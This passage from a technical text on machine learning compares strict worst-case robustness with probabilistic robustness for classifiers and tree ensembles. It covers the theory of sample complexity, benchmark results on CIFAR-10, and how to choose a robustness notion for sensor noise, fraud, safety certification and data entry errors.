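Here v is the distance from the centre of the ball at which a flat cut removes a fraction η of its volume. At η = 0, v equals ε, which gives the best strictly robust classifier, and at η = 1/2, v is 0, which gives the ordinary classifier.

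As the number of features d grows, random noise spreads over more directions, so it moves the input less in the one direction that matters. Robey and colleagues prove that for any fixed η greater than 0 and at most one half, the gap between the probabilistic error and the best ordinary error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, while the gap under the strict definition doesn't shrink. They find the same pattern for linear regression with normally distributed features.

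Their result describes large d, but the formula also gives figures for small d. Take equally common classes with m = 2 and ε = 1. The best ordinary error is 2.3 per cent, and the best strict error, which counts every input that some perturbation can push into the wrong class, is 15.9 per cent. For η = 0.01, the results are:

| Features | v | Probabilistic error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 14.3% |
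| 10 | 0.63 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 3.8% |
| 784 | 0.08 | 2.8% |

Allowing 1 per cent of perturbations to fail removes almost all of the extra error for digit images with 784 pixels, but very little of it when there are only two features. Many tabular datasets are closer to the two-feature end of this table.

The result also depends on the shape of the ball. Suppose a tree tests one feature and the noise is uniform in the box-shaped ball usual for tree ensembles. The noise crosses a threshold at distance t from the input with probability (ε − t)/(2ε). To keep this probability to at most η = 0.01, the threshold must be at least 0.98ε away, however many other features there are. In this setting, the probabilistic notion gives a large advantage only when several features must move together, as in the eight-feature example.

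### How much training data each notion needs

The second result of Robey and colleagues is about the number of training examples. For any η₀ below one half, they construct a set of candidate models for which strict learning needs a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/η₀), which is about 10 if η₀ is one in a thousand and 20 if it is one in a million. For the same set, probabilistic learning with any η from η₀ to 1 − η₀ needs only a constant number, as ordinary learning does. Because the set depends on η₀, the result doesn't show that any one set becomes easy to learn at every η. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, restates both results.

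Later work shows that the advantage isn't general. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, study learners that must return a model from a given set. In ordinary learning, such a learner can succeed whenever the set has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. Raman and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension isn't enough for probabilistic robustness. For every 0 ≤ η < 1, there is a set with a VC dimension of at most 1 on which every such learner fails, even when the noise is uniform in an ordinary ball.

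In their construction, every model makes mistakes around each of several inputs in a region of probability η, the most allowed. Each model also makes mistakes in a tiny extra region around some of these inputs, which pushes them over the limit. The extra regions differ between models, so together the models produce every possible pattern of passes and failures, even though their labels are very simple. As a result, for any amount of training data, there is a problem that one model solves perfectly but on which the learner has at least a one in seven chance of returning a model that fails on more than an eighth of inputs.

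The difficulty comes from the abrupt change at η, and Raman and colleagues give three ways around it:

- **Use a gradual loss.** If p is the failure probability at an input, one can minimize the smaller of p/η and 1 instead of counting passes and failures. With η = 0.02, a rise in p from 0.019 to 0.021 then changes the loss from 0.95 to 1, instead of from 0 to 1.
- **Compare with a stricter standard.** The learner has to do about as well at η as the best model does at a slightly smaller value η*. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(η − η*)², so a gap ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many.
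- **Train for strict robustness.** The resulting model's failure rate at η is close to the strict failure rate of the best model in the set, for any one noise distribution within the ball. The number of examples grows roughly as 1/η².

The last option suits an engineer who knows the range of the noise but not its distribution. All three guarantees cover tree ensembles with a fixed limit on the number of trees and leaves, because the set of such ensembles has a finite VC dimension. But the guarantees assume that training finds the model with the lowest loss, and growing trees one split at a time doesn't ensure this.

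### Training for one notion and testing the other

Robey and colleagues ran their experiments on neural networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their method was 93.8 per cent accurate, close to the 94.4 per cent of ordinary training. For 88.6 per cent of images, it gave the right label under at least 99 per cent of uniform perturbations, compared with 82.3 per cent of images for a standard method that trains against worst-case attacks. But under attack, their method was only 0.7 per cent accurate, while the worst-case method was 47.1 per cent accurate.

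However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods on 229 neural networks and found that worst-case training improved both kinds of robustness, while most methods aimed at random noise gave almost no protection against strong attacks. They tentatively suggest that there may be little practical need for separate probabilistic training methods.

That conclusion depends on which images one counts. The benchmark measures probabilistic robustness only on images that a network classifies correctly without noise, since it makes little sense to credit a network for staying wrong. But a less accurate network then escapes the images it finds hardest. Multiplying by accuracy gives the share of all images that pass. For one type of network on CIFAR-10, with η = 0.01 and perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel, the results are:

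| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Pass, of correctly classified images | Pass, of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| Worst share of noise, as in Robey and colleagues | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Worst-case attacks | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| Attacks in the largest failing region | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 84.8% |

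Worst-case training has one of the highest shares in the fourth column and the lowest in the fifth. Adding uniform noise to the training images does best in the fifth column and takes 3 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for worst-case training. The last method searches for the attack surrounded by the most other failures and takes 160 seconds per pass.

Worst-case training compares more favourably when the noise is larger than expected. At a bound of 0.12 per pixel, four times the first bound, the probability that a random image is classified correctly and remains so under noise is 80 per cent after worst-case training and 66 per cent after training with uniform noise. But training with normal noise also reaches 80 per cent, so part of the difference comes from the choice of training noise.

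*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) proposes a method that trains on sampled attacks but gives the most damaging ones slightly less weight. Compared with standard worst-case training on a CIFAR-10 network, it raised the average probability of withstanding large noise from 77.0 to 80.6 per cent, but the gain for smaller noise was only 0.3 points. Accuracy under attack fell from 45.8 to 32.5 per cent. With the paper's example setting for the weights, two attacks whose losses differ by 10 get weights that differ by only 1 per cent, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the weighting.

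None of these three studies includes tree ensembles, and the work on robust tree training described earlier reports strict robust accuracy but not failure probabilities. A small example shows that the two notions can favour different trees. The six training points used to explain robust splitting are negative at 3.0, 3.5 and 5.5, and positive at 5.7, 5.9 and 7.0. With uniform noise of up to 0.4, these are the numbers of points that keep the correct label with failure probability at most η:

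| η | Split at 4.5 | Split at 5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 6 |

Robust training chooses 4.5. Ordinary training chooses 5.6, which leaves the points at 5.5 and 5.7 each failing with probability 0.375. So the strict choice is also better under the probabilistic definition when η is small, and only a very permissive η reverses the order. It is an open question whether this holds for large ensembles on real data.

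### Choosing a notion for a particular use

The choice between strict and probabilistic robustness depends on what causes the perturbation, how serious a failure would be and how often people use the model. Some uses need both. A safety engineer may want a proof that the model is robust to the errors a working sensor can make, and a failure probability for the rarer errors of a faulty one.

One wrong digit can change an income of 52,000 to 92,000, so neither a small ball nor a smooth noise distribution describes data entry errors well. A five-digit number has 45 possible single-digit mistakes and 4 swaps of neighbouring digits, so a form with ten such fields has 490 variants with a single mistake. These are few enough for a computer to run the model on all of them, which determines whether the prediction is strictly robust to single mistakes. Weighting the results by how often clerks make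 each mistake also gives the failure probability.

| Setting | Notion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Probabilistic, with η based on the number of uses | Measured noise, including correlations between sensors and over time; an exact failure probability or a sampled one with its confidence level |
| Fraud | Strict, with separate bounds for each feature a fraudster can change | A proof from a sound checker, with timeouts reported as undecided; a failed attack isn't enough |
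| Safety certification | Strict if a single failure is unacceptable; otherwise probabilistic with a limit over the whole service life, plus a strict limit on the size of any error | A proof for the exact model in use, including its rounding; evidence that real errors stay within ε; a failure probability for errors that don't |
| Data entry errors | Strict for a list of common mistakes, or probabilistic if their frequencies are known | The model's output for every listed mistake; records of past corrections to show that the list and frequencies are realistic |
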